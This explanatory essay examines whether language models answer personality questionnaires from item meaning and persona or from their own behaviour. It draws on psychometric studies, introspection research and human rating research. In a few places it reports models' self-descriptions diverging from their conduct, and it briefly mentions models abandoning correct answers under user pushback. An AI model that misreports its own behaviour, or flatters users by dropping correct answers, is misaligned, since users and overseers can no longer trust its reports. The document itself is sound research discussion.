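# Do language models answer personality items from what the items mean or by describing themselves?

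## What is the difference between knowing what an item means and describing oneself?

The Big Five Inventory (BFI-44) is a questionnaire of 44 short statements that psychologists use to measure human personality. One statement is "I see myself as someone who is talkative", and people mark how far they agree with it, from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Researchers now give the same statements to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reviews earlier work which found that a model returns broadly the same personality profile each time, and that different models return recognisably different ones.

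What such a profile describes is disputed. A model that answers "4" to the talkative statement may be describing how it behaves, or it may be working out the number only from what it has learned about the meaning of "talkative" and the character it is playing. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, raise the same doubt about consistency, since similar answers to related statements may come from real dispositions or from recognising that the statements are related.

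### One item and its score

Psychologists call a published questionnaire of this kind an inventory and each statement in it an item. The trait or value that an item is meant to measure is its construct. The constructs of the BFI-44 are the Big Five, the broad traits that a standard model in psychology uses to describe people: openness (curiosity, new ideas), conscientiousness (diligence, self-control), extraversion (sociability, energy), agreeableness (kindness, cooperation) and neuroticism (worry, low mood).

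Being talkative counts towards extraversion. The key on the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* page assigns eight items to that trait. Five of them describe an extravert (talkative, full of energy, enthusiastic, assertive, outgoing) and three describe the opposite (reserved, quiet, shy). Agreement with "is reserved" lowers the extraversion score, which makes it a reverse-keyed item. The scorer has to convert such answers before adding up, as the Palacký University Olomouc's *Big Five Inventory* page instructs, and on a five-point scale that means subtracting the answer from 6. Writing x₁ for the answer to item 1, and so on:

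Extraversion = x₁ + x₁₁ + x₁₆ + x₂₆ + x₃₆ + (6 − x₆) + (6 − x₂₁) + (6 − x₃₁)

The total runs from 8 to 40. Suppose a model answers 4 to talkative, energetic, enthusiastic and outgoing, 3 to assertive, and 2 to reserved, quiet and shy. Its score is 16 + 3 + 12 = 31, or about 3.9 per item. A respondent who answered 4 to all eight items regardless of their content would score only 26, because the reverse-keyed items partly cancel the effect of agreeing with everything, a habit psychologists call acquiescence.

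Researchers have to write a request to give a model an item, and they do this in different ways. *R.U.Psycho?* (Schelb, Borin and colleagues, 2025) begins with a system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, which tells the model to act like a named survey participant, such as "Ms. Kim". The item and its five labelled options follow, and the model must return one option in a fixed format. Contreras put each item to each of 25 models 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation, and took the mean. Song and colleagues presented the scale once from low to high and once from high to low, because models are sensitive to the order of the options, and averaged the results. The "4" in a table of results is therefore often an average of many answers.

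Asking a model to be Ms. Kim is asking it to play a role. Other researchers explicitly ask for self-description. One prompt in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) tells the model to answer "from your usual stable tendencies", forbids role-play, and offers "N/A" for items that have no stable counterpart in an AI. These instructions don't establish how the model arrives at its answer, because a model with no access to its own tendencies can still produce a number.

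### Who is answering

In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict how text continues, using an enormous body of writing. This teaches it to continue a text in almost anyone's voice. Instruction tuning then turns the model into an assistant that follows requests. Post-training is the wider term for instruction tuning and any other training that comes after pretraining. The character the model speaks as is its persona. A prompt can set the persona, as with Ms. Kim, and so can training.

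Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, call the trained character the Assistant and liken it to a character in a story that the model writes. They think chatbot users mostly interact with this character, and that its traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. They are unsure how complete this account is, but it shows that the "I" in "I see myself as someone who is talkative" could refer to at least two things, the character or the network that produces the character's lines.

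Here, the model's own behavioural tendencies are the patterns in what it does across many conversations. For talkativeness, they would include how long its replies are and how often they contain things nobody asked for.

### Three ways to arrive at a 4

A model might simply recall the item, since the inventory dates from 1991 and its wording is widely available online. UBC Sauder's *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* page, for example, prints the talkative item with "Extraversion" in brackets. If the pretraining data included pages like that, along with filled-in questionnaires and discussions of them, the model may answer "4" just because it usually comes next in such text.

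The model might also infer its answer from the item's meaning and what it knows about the Assistant. For example, a talkative person says a lot, and the Assistant is forthcoming and likes to explain, so the model answers 4. This would work equally well for a newly written item, because the model doesn't need to have seen the published inventory. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) gives models this kind of task. The model reads text written by a particular person, or in a second experiment only a profile of that person's traits, and answers Big Five items as that person. The model's own talkativeness should not affect its answers. Similarly, an actor who knows the play can fill in the BFI-44 for Hamlet, and the answers would describe Hamlet rather than the actor.

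The trait-semantics account is the hypothesis that models answer inventories from what the items mean and what fits the persona, with some help from recall, rather than from their own behavioural tendencies, even when nobody has asked them to play someone else.

On the rival self-description account, the answer depends on those tendencies. The model has acquired a habit of writing at length, and whatever underlies that habit also helps produce the "4". This process need not resemble human introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a deliberately lightweight conception, on which a report counts as introspective if a suitable causal chain connects it to the state it reports. Its example is a model inferring its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues,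 2024) uses a stricter definition, on which introspective knowledge comes from internal states and is neither contained in the training data nor derivable from it. This definition excludes recall.

Examining the "4" more closely will not distinguish these three possibilities, and neither will asking thirty times, because any of them could produce the same answer every time.

### What would have to change the answer

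A counterfactual question does better: would the answer change if the model's behaviour changed and the description of its persona did not?

Suppose a model answers 4 to an item about talkativeness, and researchers then train it further on thousands of curt replies that never mention talkativeness or brevity. Suppose it now writes one line where it used to write five paragraphs. If its answer to the same item, under the same prompt, drops to 2, the answer depended on the model's tendency to write at length, or at least on something that changed with it. If the answer stays at 4, it came from elsewhere. In the reverse experiment, researchers would tell the model that it is a person of few words while somehow holding the length of its replies constant. The trait-semantics account predicts that the answer will then change although the behaviour has not.

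Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls a model's description of its internal state grounded if the description would have been different when the state was different. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts the same condition. Lindsey gives an example of a report that doesn't meet it. A model may correctly describe itself as "a transformer-based language model" (the transformer is the standard design for such networks), but it gives this answer because developers trained it to, not because it inspected its own architecture.

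Grounding is one of four conditions that Lindsey sets for introspective awareness. The others are that the report be accurate, that the state's influence on the report not pass through text the model has already written, and that the model represent the state to itself before reporting it. The self-description account requires only a dependence like grounding, so an answer that was always one point too high could satisfy it. The account also implies nothing about consciousness, because it concerns what causes an answer and not whether there is any experience behind it.

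The condition can be tested, at least for momentary internal states. Lindsey inserted the activity pattern for a known concept into a model's internal processing and checked whether the model reported it. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the insertion and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. A model that can report such a state might still be unable to report a lasting trait such as talkativeness.

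A match between a model's answers and its behaviour doesn't show that the model is describing itself, because the two can match for other reasons. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) had models choose between products on behalf of invented characters and then state how much weight each character gave to price, noise and so on. Before any training on the task, all but the smallest model gave statements that agreed with their choices better than chance. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that both the choices and the statements came from common sense. For example, a model might pick the quiet washing machine and say that quietness matters because most people prefer a quiet one.

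They then trained models on randomly drawn preferences, which common sense could not predict, and never trained them to state those preferences. Early in training, one model's choices already followed its assigned preferences closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its statements correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. Later in training, the first correlation had risen only to 0.92, while the second had risen to 0.83. A model can therefore have a firmly established tendency while its description of that tendency is mostly disconnected from it.

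### If the persona is the self

One objection draws on *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), which holds that to the extent a model has a "self", that self is the Assistant character. If so, a model that answers from its knowledge of the Assistant is answering from knowledge of itself, and the two accounts no longer differ. People answer in much the same way. When asked whether we are talkative, most of us rely on our idea of ourselves rather than counting our conversations.

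The protest is stronger because of how developers make these characters. In *Open Character Training* (2025), the model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and is then trained on them, so its self-descriptions partly form it. Knowledge about a persona can also produce the behaviour it describes. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, though its training included no demonstrations of this.

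Much of this is right, and the criterion can accommodate it. If a single stored character produces both the long replies and the "4", altering that character would alter both, and the answer counts as self-description. Marks and colleagues would expect training on curt replies to work this way, by making the Assistant more like a character who writes curtly. But not all knowledge of the persona need be of this kind. A model may have absorbed the statement that assistants like itself are forthcoming, and answer from that, while the length of its replies comes from habits that training rewarded for unrelated reasons. The "4" may still be true, just as a new employee may be right to say the staff are friendly after reading so in the company brochure. If surly people replaced the staff, the employee would still call them friendly as long as the brochure did.

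There is some evidence that models describe themselves using a general picture of AI assistants. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, for instance how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. When the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their measured behaviour at 0.24. When they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the correlation was 0.28. The evaluations did not use personality inventory items, and a general picture of assistants will be true of a given model wherever assistants are much alike. But since asking about agents in general did not lower the correlation, it is hard to say that the models' predictions drew on knowledge of their own character in particular.

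In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) had models write descriptions of themselves, gave the descriptions to other models, and measured whether the readers' choices on 110 two-way questions came closer to the writer's. In a comparison using about half of the questions, descriptions from a writer working under an explicit policy that assigned it preferences moved readers 0.185 closer on a scale from 0 to 1, while the policy text itself moved them 0.198 closer. Descriptions that models wrote of their ordinary assistant selves gave no gain on average. Babu and colleagues caution against concluding that models know their assigned characters but not their own, because the writer with a policy had the specification in its prompt, the ordinary profiles left readers less room to improve, and a description that doesn't bring readers closer may still be accurate and grounded. The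 assigned case is still a clear example of answering from a persona, because the persona is a text the model can read.

The distinction matters when behaviour and persona differ, as they do whenever a developer changes one without the other. Blandfort and Pawar found such a mismatch when they trained four models on records of the models' own conduct. The training improved some of the self-predictions but also changed the conduct, so each model was now partly describing its earlier behaviour. Someone who trained a chatbot to be brief and then checked the result with the BFI-44 would see the change if the answers depended on behaviour, but could miss it entirely if they depended on the persona. Contreras suggests that post-training may produce a coherent "helpful assistant" way of talking about oneself without making it match what the model does, though whether answers and conduct match has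 to be measured.

The same account need not hold for every item or every model. "Is talkative" has an obvious counterpart in the length of a model's replies, but "is relaxed, handles stress well" does not, so a model could report its behaviour on the first and make up an answer to the second. In the product-choice experiments of Atkinson and colleagues, Qwen3 models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, learned to describe its randomly assigned preferences with any accuracy. A single answer can also draw on both behaviour and persona. If a model's average on the talkative item fell from 4.3 to 3.9 after the training on curt replies, and the fall was larger than chance would explain, its behaviour would have influenced the answer, though most of the answer would quite possibly still come from the persona.

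## How can item meaning and a persona produce a coherent profile?

The trait-semantics account has to explain the pattern across a model's answers as well as each individual rating. A model that agrees it is talkative will usually also agree that it is outgoing and disagree that it is quiet. When people's answers are consistent in this way, psychologists take it as a sign that the items measure one underlying trait. But a model could produce the same pattern with a short calculation that doesn't use any information about its own behaviour.

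### A calculation without behaviour

Suppose a model is given the item "is talkative", links talkativeness to extraversion, compares the item with its persona's level of extraversion, and picks the point on the scale that fits. A network need not perform these steps in order or separately, but spelling them out makes the idea precise enough to calculate with.

Models can recognise which trait an item measures. Song and colleagues showed seven models one item at a time, along with the definition of a trait or value, and asked whether the item measured it. They scored the replies with F1, which penalises both missed matches and false ones and has a maximum of 1. The average on the BFI-44 was 0.83, and GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.98.

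As a toy model, take:

answer = 3 + 2 × (item's loading on the trait) × (persona's level on the trait)

The 3 is the midpoint of the five-point scale. The loading runs from −1 to 1 and measures how strongly the item expresses the trait, with negative values for reverse-keyed items. The persona's level also runs from −1 (as introverted as possible) to 1 (as extraverted as possible). A persona with a level of 0 answers 3 to every item.

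A persona with a level of 0.5 is moderately extraverted. If "talkative" has a loading of 0.9, the persona's answer is 3 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 3.9. If "reserved" has a loading of −0.8, the answer is 2.2, which reverse-scores to 6 − 2.2 = 3.8. The table shows the same calculation for all eight extraversion items of the BFI-44, with loadings chosen only for illustration.

| Item | Loading | Answer | After reverse-scoring |
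|---|---|---|---|
| talkative | 0.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| full of energy | 0.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| enthusiastic | 0.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| assertive | 0.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| outgoing | 0.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| reserved | −0.8 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| quiet | −0.9 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| shy | −0.7 | 2.3 | 3.7 |

The total is 30.2, or about 3.8 per item, and all scored answers are within 0.3 of each other. A respondent who understands what "reserved" means can answer the reverse-keyed items consistently with the rest.

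A full profile needs only one persona level for each trait. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that recent models consistently score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism, which is roughly how one would describe a good assistant. If the persona's neuroticism is −0.6 and the item "is relaxed, handles stress well" has a loading of −0.8, the formula gives an answer of 3.96. That answer is sensible even though it is hard to say what handling stress would be for a language model.

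### Why consistency comes for free

Psychologists often measure how well items hang together with Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of k items it is

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total score)

where the variances are taken across respondents. If the items rise and fall together, the total varies far more than the separate items would suggest, and alpha approaches 1.

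With a language model, researchers have to create the respondents, usually by varying the prompt. In the toy model, this means varying the persona's level. All eight scored answers then move up and down with it, and the loadings in the table give an alpha of 0.997. Real answers are noisier, but alpha is still 0.95 if the persona levels have a standard deviation of 0.5 and each answer gets its own random error of the same size.

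Real models have produced similar figures. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave each model 1,250 versions of the questionnaire prompt, combining 50 short biographies with different instructions and response formats. For Google's instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM 62B, alpha and two related measures averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. For PaLM 62B, its counterpart without instruction tuning, alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67 across the traits.

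Under the toy model, a language model that can't follow the instruction to be someone has no persona level to apply to the items. Serapio-García and colleagues suggest that the abilities behind instruction-following and language understanding also help models emulate personality. Instruction tuning may also give a model steadier tendencies, which it then reports, and high consistency fits both explanations.

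### The same answers from behaviour

To turn the toy model into a version of the self-description account, replace the persona's level with the level of the trait in the model's actual behaviour:

answer = 3 + 2 × (item's loading on the trait) × (behaviour's level on the trait)

If the model behaves as extravertedly as its persona is supposed to be, this level is also 0.5. The answers to "talkative" and "reserved" are again 3.9 and 2.2, and the total and the consistency are unchanged, so we can't tell from the answers which formula produced them. Adding more items doesn't help, because both formulas multiply the same 0.5 by each new item's loading.

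A mixture is just as hard to detect. Let w be the weight of behaviour and 1 − w the weight of the persona, so that

level = w × behaviour + (1 − w) × persona

If behaviour and persona are both 0.5, the level is 0.5 whatever w is, so the weight matters only when the two differ. Suppose the model from the earlier example that researchers trained to write curtly now has behaviour at −0.5, while its persona remains at 0.5. Its answer to "talkative" becomes 3.9 − 1.8w, which is 3.9 if only the persona counts and 2.1 if only behaviour does. If the observed answer were 3.4, w would be about 0.28.

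That last figure assumes that someone has measured both levels on a common scale, and it is not obvious how many words per reply correspond to an extraversion of 0.5. The direction an answer moves is easier to interpret than how far it moves. Developers also generally want the assistant's character and conduct to match, so in the ordinary case, when a finished chatbot fills in a questionnaire, its answers probably can't show whether it is responding to what the items mean or describing itself.

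### Setting the level with a prompt

The persona's level is the easiest part of the calculation to change, because a researcher can tell the model who to be. Serapio-García and colleagues did this on a large scale. They expanded their 2023 preprint to cover 18 models and later published a peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

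They began with a published list of paired adjectives that mark the two ends of each Big Five trait, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion, and expanded it to 104 adjectives. They used qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" to create nine levels per trait. Their sample prompt for the lowest level of openness lists twelve descriptions, including "extremely unimaginative" and "extremely uncreative", and then says the person likes gardening and baking pies. Combining five traits, nine levels and 50 biographies produced 2,250 prompts. For each prompt, the model rated the 300 items of the IPIP-NEO, a longer Big Five inventory. It saw each item separately so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

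The scores followed the prompts closely. In eleven of the twelve models tested, the rank correlation between the requested level and the score averaged at least 0.80 over the five traits. Flan-PaLM 540B had a median extraversion score of 1.07 at the lowest level and 4.98 at the highest, and its scores moved by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4 over the five traits. GPT-4o's extraversion score went from 1.02 to 4.90. Mistral 7B Instruct, a much smaller model, moved by only 0.78 points on average.

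The traits also moved fairly independently. One Flan-PaLM model's median openness stayed near 3 while prompts changed its other four traits. Setting all five traits at once was harder. Flan-PaLM 540B's average movement fell to 2.53 points. Llama 2-Chat 70B's agreeableness went from 1.37 to 4.41 when the prompt set that trait alone, but only from 2.42 to 3.62 when it set all five. So a prompt can set something like a separate level for each trait, at least in large models, though the levels interfere with one another.

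Serapio-García and colleagues then checked whether the personas affected anything besides questionnaire answers. They gave the same 2,250 descriptions to four of the models, asked them to write Facebook status updates as the person described, and used an automated tool to rate the personality expressed in the text. Questionnaire scores correlated with these ratings at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

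This is good evidence that a persona can shape writing as well as ratings. It does little to help us choose between the accounts, because the same prompt shaped both the writing and the ratings. A model told to be extremely talkative will write chatty posts and agree that it is talkative, so the two would correlate even if neither influenced the other. In the toy model, this is the case where the prompt moves persona and behaviour together and the two formulas agree. Gregory Serapio-García, quoted in St John's College's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, warns that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and still behave aggressively in a real task with the same prompts.

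### How much of this is matching words?

A model told that it is "extremely talkative" can agree with the BFI-44 item "is talkative" by matching the repeated word, with little need for a concept of extraversion. Persona prompts built from trait adjectives can therefore make models seem better at answering from item meaning than they are.

Word-matching can't account for everything in the shaping experiment, because the IPIP-NEO consists largely of phrases rather than single adjectives. Going from "talkative" to "I am the life of the party" requires some knowledge of what sociable people are like. But other pairs are closer in wording. For example, the adjectives include "cooperative", and one statement in the sample prompts is "I value cooperation over competition".

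Some prompts name the traits outright. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) told models to answer a questionnaire as if they were "positive in openness, positive in conscientiousness" and so on through the Big Five. To test whether models can acquire a personality from essays, they fine-tuned five models on about 2,100 essays by people with known Big Five profiles. Each trait was either high or low, which gives 32 possible profiles, and they counted how many of these a model reproduced in full on the IPIP-NEO.

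The training reduced the variability of answers by roughly 15% to 33%, but it did not make them fit the profiles. No version of any model got more than 3 of the 32 profiles right, where guessing would get 1, and Gemma-7B already got 3 right before any training on essays.

The count is strict, since a model that got each trait right 60% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right only about 8% of the time. The models were also small or old, and the most capable was GPT-3.5. Even so, naming a trait in the prompt evidently doesn't guarantee that the answers will match it, and answers can become more stable without getting closer to the intended persona.

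### Personas that name no trait

A better test of semantic knowledge uses a persona whose description leaves the trait out. Song and colleagues did this with values rather than personality traits. They told seven models to be a member of one of eight groups: men, women, people aged 20–39, people over 80, right-wing people, left-wing people, and people with or without a university education. The models then completed the 40-item and 21-item versions of the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40 and PVQ-21), which cover ten basic values such as benevolence, power and hedonism. The prompt names only the group, so to score well a model has to know something about what old or left-wing people, for example, tend to value.

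For each group, Song and colleagues recorded how the persona shifted the model's ten value scores from its ordinary profile. They used cosine similarity to compare these shifts with the differences between real groups in the European Social Survey. A cosine of 1 means the persona shifted the values in the same proportions as in the human data, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the exact reverse.

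The mean cosine was 0.60 on the PVQ-40 and 0.47 on the PVQ-21. The two age groups matched best on the PVQ-40, at 0.95 for the young and 0.89 for the old, while women (0.06) and the university-educated (0.10) hardly matched. The shifts were also more than three times as large as the human differences, relative to the spread of the ten values in the starting profile. A model answering from general ideas about what old or right-wing people are like might well exaggerate in this way.

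Song and colleagues then looked for the same shifts in how models respond to users. They used 104 real queries, each with five ready-made replies that earlier human ratings had linked to particular values, and calculated each reply's probability under the model. The personas changed these probabilities, but not in the human pattern. The mean cosine was −0.03, and the direction of change matched the human direction in 40 of 80 comparisons, the number expected by chance, compared with 62 on the PVQ-40.

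The figures based on response probabilities have opposite signs for opposite groups, at −0.59 for men and +0.62 for women, and −0.69 for right-wing and +0.65 for left-wing personas. Song and colleagues describe this as incoherence in the direction of the shifts. It may occur because any persona shifts a model's replies in the same direction. Men and women differ from the overall average in opposite directions, so the same shift would appear to match one group and be reversed for the other.

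This seems to conflict with the Facebook experiment, where the text did follow the persona, but the two studies used different tasks. Serapio-García and colleagues described a character with many adjectives and asked the model to write posts as that character. Song and colleagues named a demographic group and then measured replies to someone else's question. Their measure also covers only fixed replies, so it could miss a persona that appears in freely written text.

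Within those limits, the persona and the behaviour differed in this case, and the questionnaire answers matched the persona. In the mixture formula, w would be small. A defender of the self-description account can easily accept that, since a model told to be over 80 is not being asked about itself.

### Does a persona have a fixed level?

The toy model treats a persona's level as one number that works the same way in every question. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (September 2026) give reasons to doubt this. They tested seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each before and after post-training. They changed one of 57 attributes at a time, for example from high to low risk tolerance, and measured how the odds of choosing answer A over answer B changed. The questions were about opinions, decisions and social judgments rather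 than inventory items.

Post-training multiplied the average strength of persona effects by between 0.76 and 4.96, depending on the pair. The change also varied by attribute. In OLMo-3, the first stage of post-training strengthened most effects but weakened the effect of gender in all three kinds of question.

Zhou and colleagues fitted multipliers for how post-training changes each attribute's effect on answers to each kind of question, then used them to predict answers to 45 new questions. In OLMo-3, these predictions were modestly better than those from a single overall multiplier, reducing the typical error from 1.054 to 1.010 in log odds. But multipliers fitted to another pair of models, even after adjustment for overall strength, did worse than the single multiplier in 40 of 42 cases. When the prompt was reworded, multipliers fitted to the new wording predicted better than the old ones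 adjusted for overall strength in all six pairs tested.

A trait statement also has much less effect when it is part of a fuller description. When Zhou and colleagues inserted a single trait statement into a long profile of a person, its effect in the models before post-training fell to between 2% and 10% of its effect alone. They can't say whether the other details changed the statement's meaning or the length of the prompt diluted its effect.

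These results are consistent with the basic calculation, but the persona level would have to vary with the model, the wording and the rest of the prompt. It is therefore risky to use experiments with a single adjective or demographic label to infer how a rich character like the Assistant answers.

### From a prompted persona to an unprompted model

Persona experiments show that many models can use the meaning of an item to work out what a description implies for it and choose a fitting answer. For demographic groups, they can do this even when the prompt doesn't name the trait. Models may do the same when nobody gives them a persona, with the Assistant in place of Ms. Kim, but these experiments don't establish that. This explanation would be simpler, because the model would need no separate machinery for questions about itself.

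But a model that can answer for someone else from a description may still answer for itself from information about its own behaviour. To settle this, we would need the reverse experiment described earlier, which changes the model's idea of the Assistant while holding the model's behaviour constant. Telling the model to be someone else doesn't do this, because it gives the model a new description and asks the model to use it.

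Even the impressive consistency figures for Flan-PaLM come from models given a persona. Serapio-García and colleagues put a biography in every questionnaire prompt, including those that set no trait level, and told the model to answer in a way that matched it. One biography, for example, described a person who worked in an animal shelter and liked mushroom ravioli.

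## How far does item meaning explain human answers?

The same question arose about people in the 1970s, when the anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade proposed the systematic distortion hypothesis. They argued that when we rate someone's personality from memory, the ratings correlate mostly because the words are similar in meaning, and much less because the behaviours occur together. A rater who remembers a colleague as talkative will tend to call her outgoing too, however outgoing she actually was. *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?* (Leising, Borgstede and colleagues, 2025) takes as its motto D'Andrade's 1965 warning about how easy it is to "confuse propositions about the world with propositions about language".

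### Counting behaviour and remembering it

Romer and Revelle (1984) explain in *Personality Traits*, their critique of the hypothesis, that the evidence came from comparing three tables. Each table has one row and one column for every kind of behaviour under study, such as boasting or talking at meals. To make the first table, observers watch a group of people and count how often each person does each thing, and the researchers correlate the counts. To make the second, the same observers rate the same people from memory, and the researchers correlate the ratings. The third contains judgments of how similar the labels for the behaviours are in meaning. The researchers then correlate the tables with one another, cell by cell.

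In the seven studies that Shweder and D'Andrade reviewed, the memory table correlated at 0.75 on average with the table of meanings, but at only about 0.25 with the table of counted behaviour. Theodore Newcomb's 1931 study of 30 boys at a summer camp shows how far remembered behaviour can differ from recorded behaviour. In the observers' records, boys who loudly expressed delight or disapproval were hardly more likely than the others to spend a lot of time talking at meals (a correlation of 0.08). In ratings made afterwards, the same two behaviours correlated at 0.92.

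Shweder and D'Andrade claimed that the organisation into traits comes from the raters, though they did not deny that people differ in lasting ways. Their claim is close to the trait-semantics account, with a human rater in place of the model.

Jack Block and two colleagues objected in 1979 that counting behaviours is too crude a way to capture a psychological concept. Shweder and D'Andrade agreed but considered the objection irrelevant, because they were testing memory and needed something simple to compare it with. Romer and Revelle thought the crudeness mattered much more. Observers usually recorded each act under only one category, so an act recorded as "dominant" could not also count as "extraverted", and the counts could not show the overlap between the two. In the extreme case, where each of eight categories occurs once in eight observations, every pair of counts correlates at −1/7,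 or about −0.14, even when two categories mean nearly the same thing.

To show the effect, they had eight graduate students read 32 sentences about eight invented men, such as "Rick was self-confident at the meeting". Four students picked the one trait out of eight that best described each sentence. The other four rated each sentence on all eight traits. Everyone then rated the men from memory.

| Average correlation between tables | One trait per sentence | Ratings on all eight traits |
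|---|---|---|
| Meaning and memory | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Meaning and immediate record | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Immediate record and memory | 0.45 | 0.91 |

The students who picked one trait reproduced Shweder and D'Andrade's pattern. The pattern disappeared among those who used all eight scales, because meaning shaped their immediate records at least as much as their memories. Romer and Revelle also multiplied 0.71 by 0.91 to get 0.65, which is close to the 0.63 between meaning and memory. So meaning could have influenced how the students first described the men, and their memories could have simply preserved that influence.

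Four people per group is very few, and the students read trait words rather than watching anyone behave. The experiment shows that the recording method can produce the pattern, but not that it did so at the summer camp. The result also supports much of the opposing view, because it leaves no description of behaviour that is free of word meanings. Romer and Revelle accept this but think it harmless, because someone who rates a man as talkative and therefore not quiet is using the words correctly.

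Other researchers replied by questioning what "similarity of meaning" covers. In *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, Semin and Greenslade argued that the hypothesis overlooks the difference between verbs for particular behaviours and adjectives for traits, which serve different functions in describing people. Stolier, Hehman and Freeman (2020) found evidence that people learn which traits go together partly from how personalities are actually structured. If they are right, some of what looks like mere similarity of meaning reflects real behaviour, and a match between ratings and meanings doesn't show that the ratings are wrong.

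Leising and colleagues distinguish two situations that this dispute often conflates. Ratings of "punctual" and "reliable" may correlate because both depend on how late someone turns up. If lateness affects the first rating with a strength of 0.8 and the second with a strength of 0.6, and nothing else connects them, they will correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The lateness is real and both ratings may be fair, but they describe only one behaviour. Headache and dizziness, however, are different things that a brain injury can cause together. A correlation between ratings looks the same in both situations. Ratings may also correlate because one behaviour leads to another, or because the rater likes the person or tends to agree with everything.

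### Predicting answers from the wording

By the 2010s software could estimate similarity of meaning from text, so researchers no longer needed human judges to fill in the third table. Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Survey Responses*, applied such software to surveys about leadership, motivation and other workplace matters. One of their methods, latent semantic analysis, starts from a record of which texts each word occurs in and compresses it to a few hundred numbers per word. Words that occur in similar texts get similar numbers, and the software combines the numbers for an item's words to compare that item with any other. Another method used WordNet, a dictionary that linguists arranged as a branching tree, and scored the similarity of two sentences by how close their words are in the tree.

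Neither calculation used anybody's answers. A leadership questionnaire with 45 items has 45 × 44 ÷ 2 = 990 pairs of items, and for each pair the researchers could compare the similarity of the wording with the correlation between people's answers. Arnulf and colleagues report that similarity explained 60% to 86% of the variance in the response patterns. Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, report that in the same study similarity alone explained 47% to 79% in three samples, and that similarity combined with which scale each item belonged to explained 68% to 87%. These percentages describe differences between pairs of items, not between people.

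*Measuring the menu, not the food* (2024), a review that defends this line of work, points out that people answered the leadership questionnaire in Norwegian while the software analysed the English version. The result therefore didn't depend on people and software processing the same words. Arnulf and colleagues concluded that what items mean largely determines how answers to them correlate, and called this the semantic theory of survey response.

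Their abstract notes one exception, a personality test. According to Yanitski and Westbury, the wording of this five-factor inventory predicted almost nothing about the answers. Arnulf's group later suggested, tentatively, that personality inventories cover a wide range of past behaviour, so the answers contain information that the wording doesn't. If so, people's own histories would matter more in personality tests than in other surveys, which would support the idea that people answer these tests by describing themselves.

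But the software may also have been at fault, because the early methods represented words rather than whole sentences. Newer methods do better. Yanitski and Westbury used a sentence-embedding model, which converts each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared the wording of 50 Big Five items with the answers of 874,434 people. For pairs of items, similarity in meaning correlated at 0.46 with the correlation between people's answers. This corresponds to about 21% of the variance, well below the figures for the workplace surveys. Yanitski and Westbury also extracted factors from the text alone. The factor for openness closely matched its human counterpart (0.92, where 1 is identical), but the best match for agreeableness reached only 0.52, because two of the factors mixed agreeableness with extraversion.

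Even newer software handles opposites poorly. Reverse-keyed items were about as similar to the items they contradict (0.58) as items from different traits were to each other (0.57). The measure misses what a person or chatbot would know from understanding that talking a lot is the opposite of being quiet, so the 0.46 may understate how much meaning can predict.

Hommel and Arslan (2025), in *Language Models Accurately Infer Correlations Between Psychological Items and Scales*, trained a sentence-embedding model to place contradictory sentences far apart, then trained it further on correlations between people's answers to survey items. The resulting model, SurveyBot3000, uses the wording of two items to predict how answers to them will correlate. Its predictions correlated with the correlations in people's actual answers at 0.71 in a pilot study and 0.59 in a later study, in which 450 new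 participants answered novel items. Predictions for whole scales were better, at 0.89 in the pilot and 0.84 in the later study, presumably because errors on single items partly cancel out.

A correlation of 0.59 leaves about two thirds of the variation between item pairs unexplained. The explained part may not come from meaning alone, because the training included human answers to other items. A reviewer whose comments appear in Vuorre's *Using large language models to predict relationships among survey scales and items* (2025) added that even the original embedding model might have learned which items appear together in online questionnaires, or how socially desirable they sound. Hommel and Arslan searched that model's pretraining data for leaks and concluded that these did not explain the accuracy, but such a search can't rule out the influence of social desirability.

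### How much survives rewording

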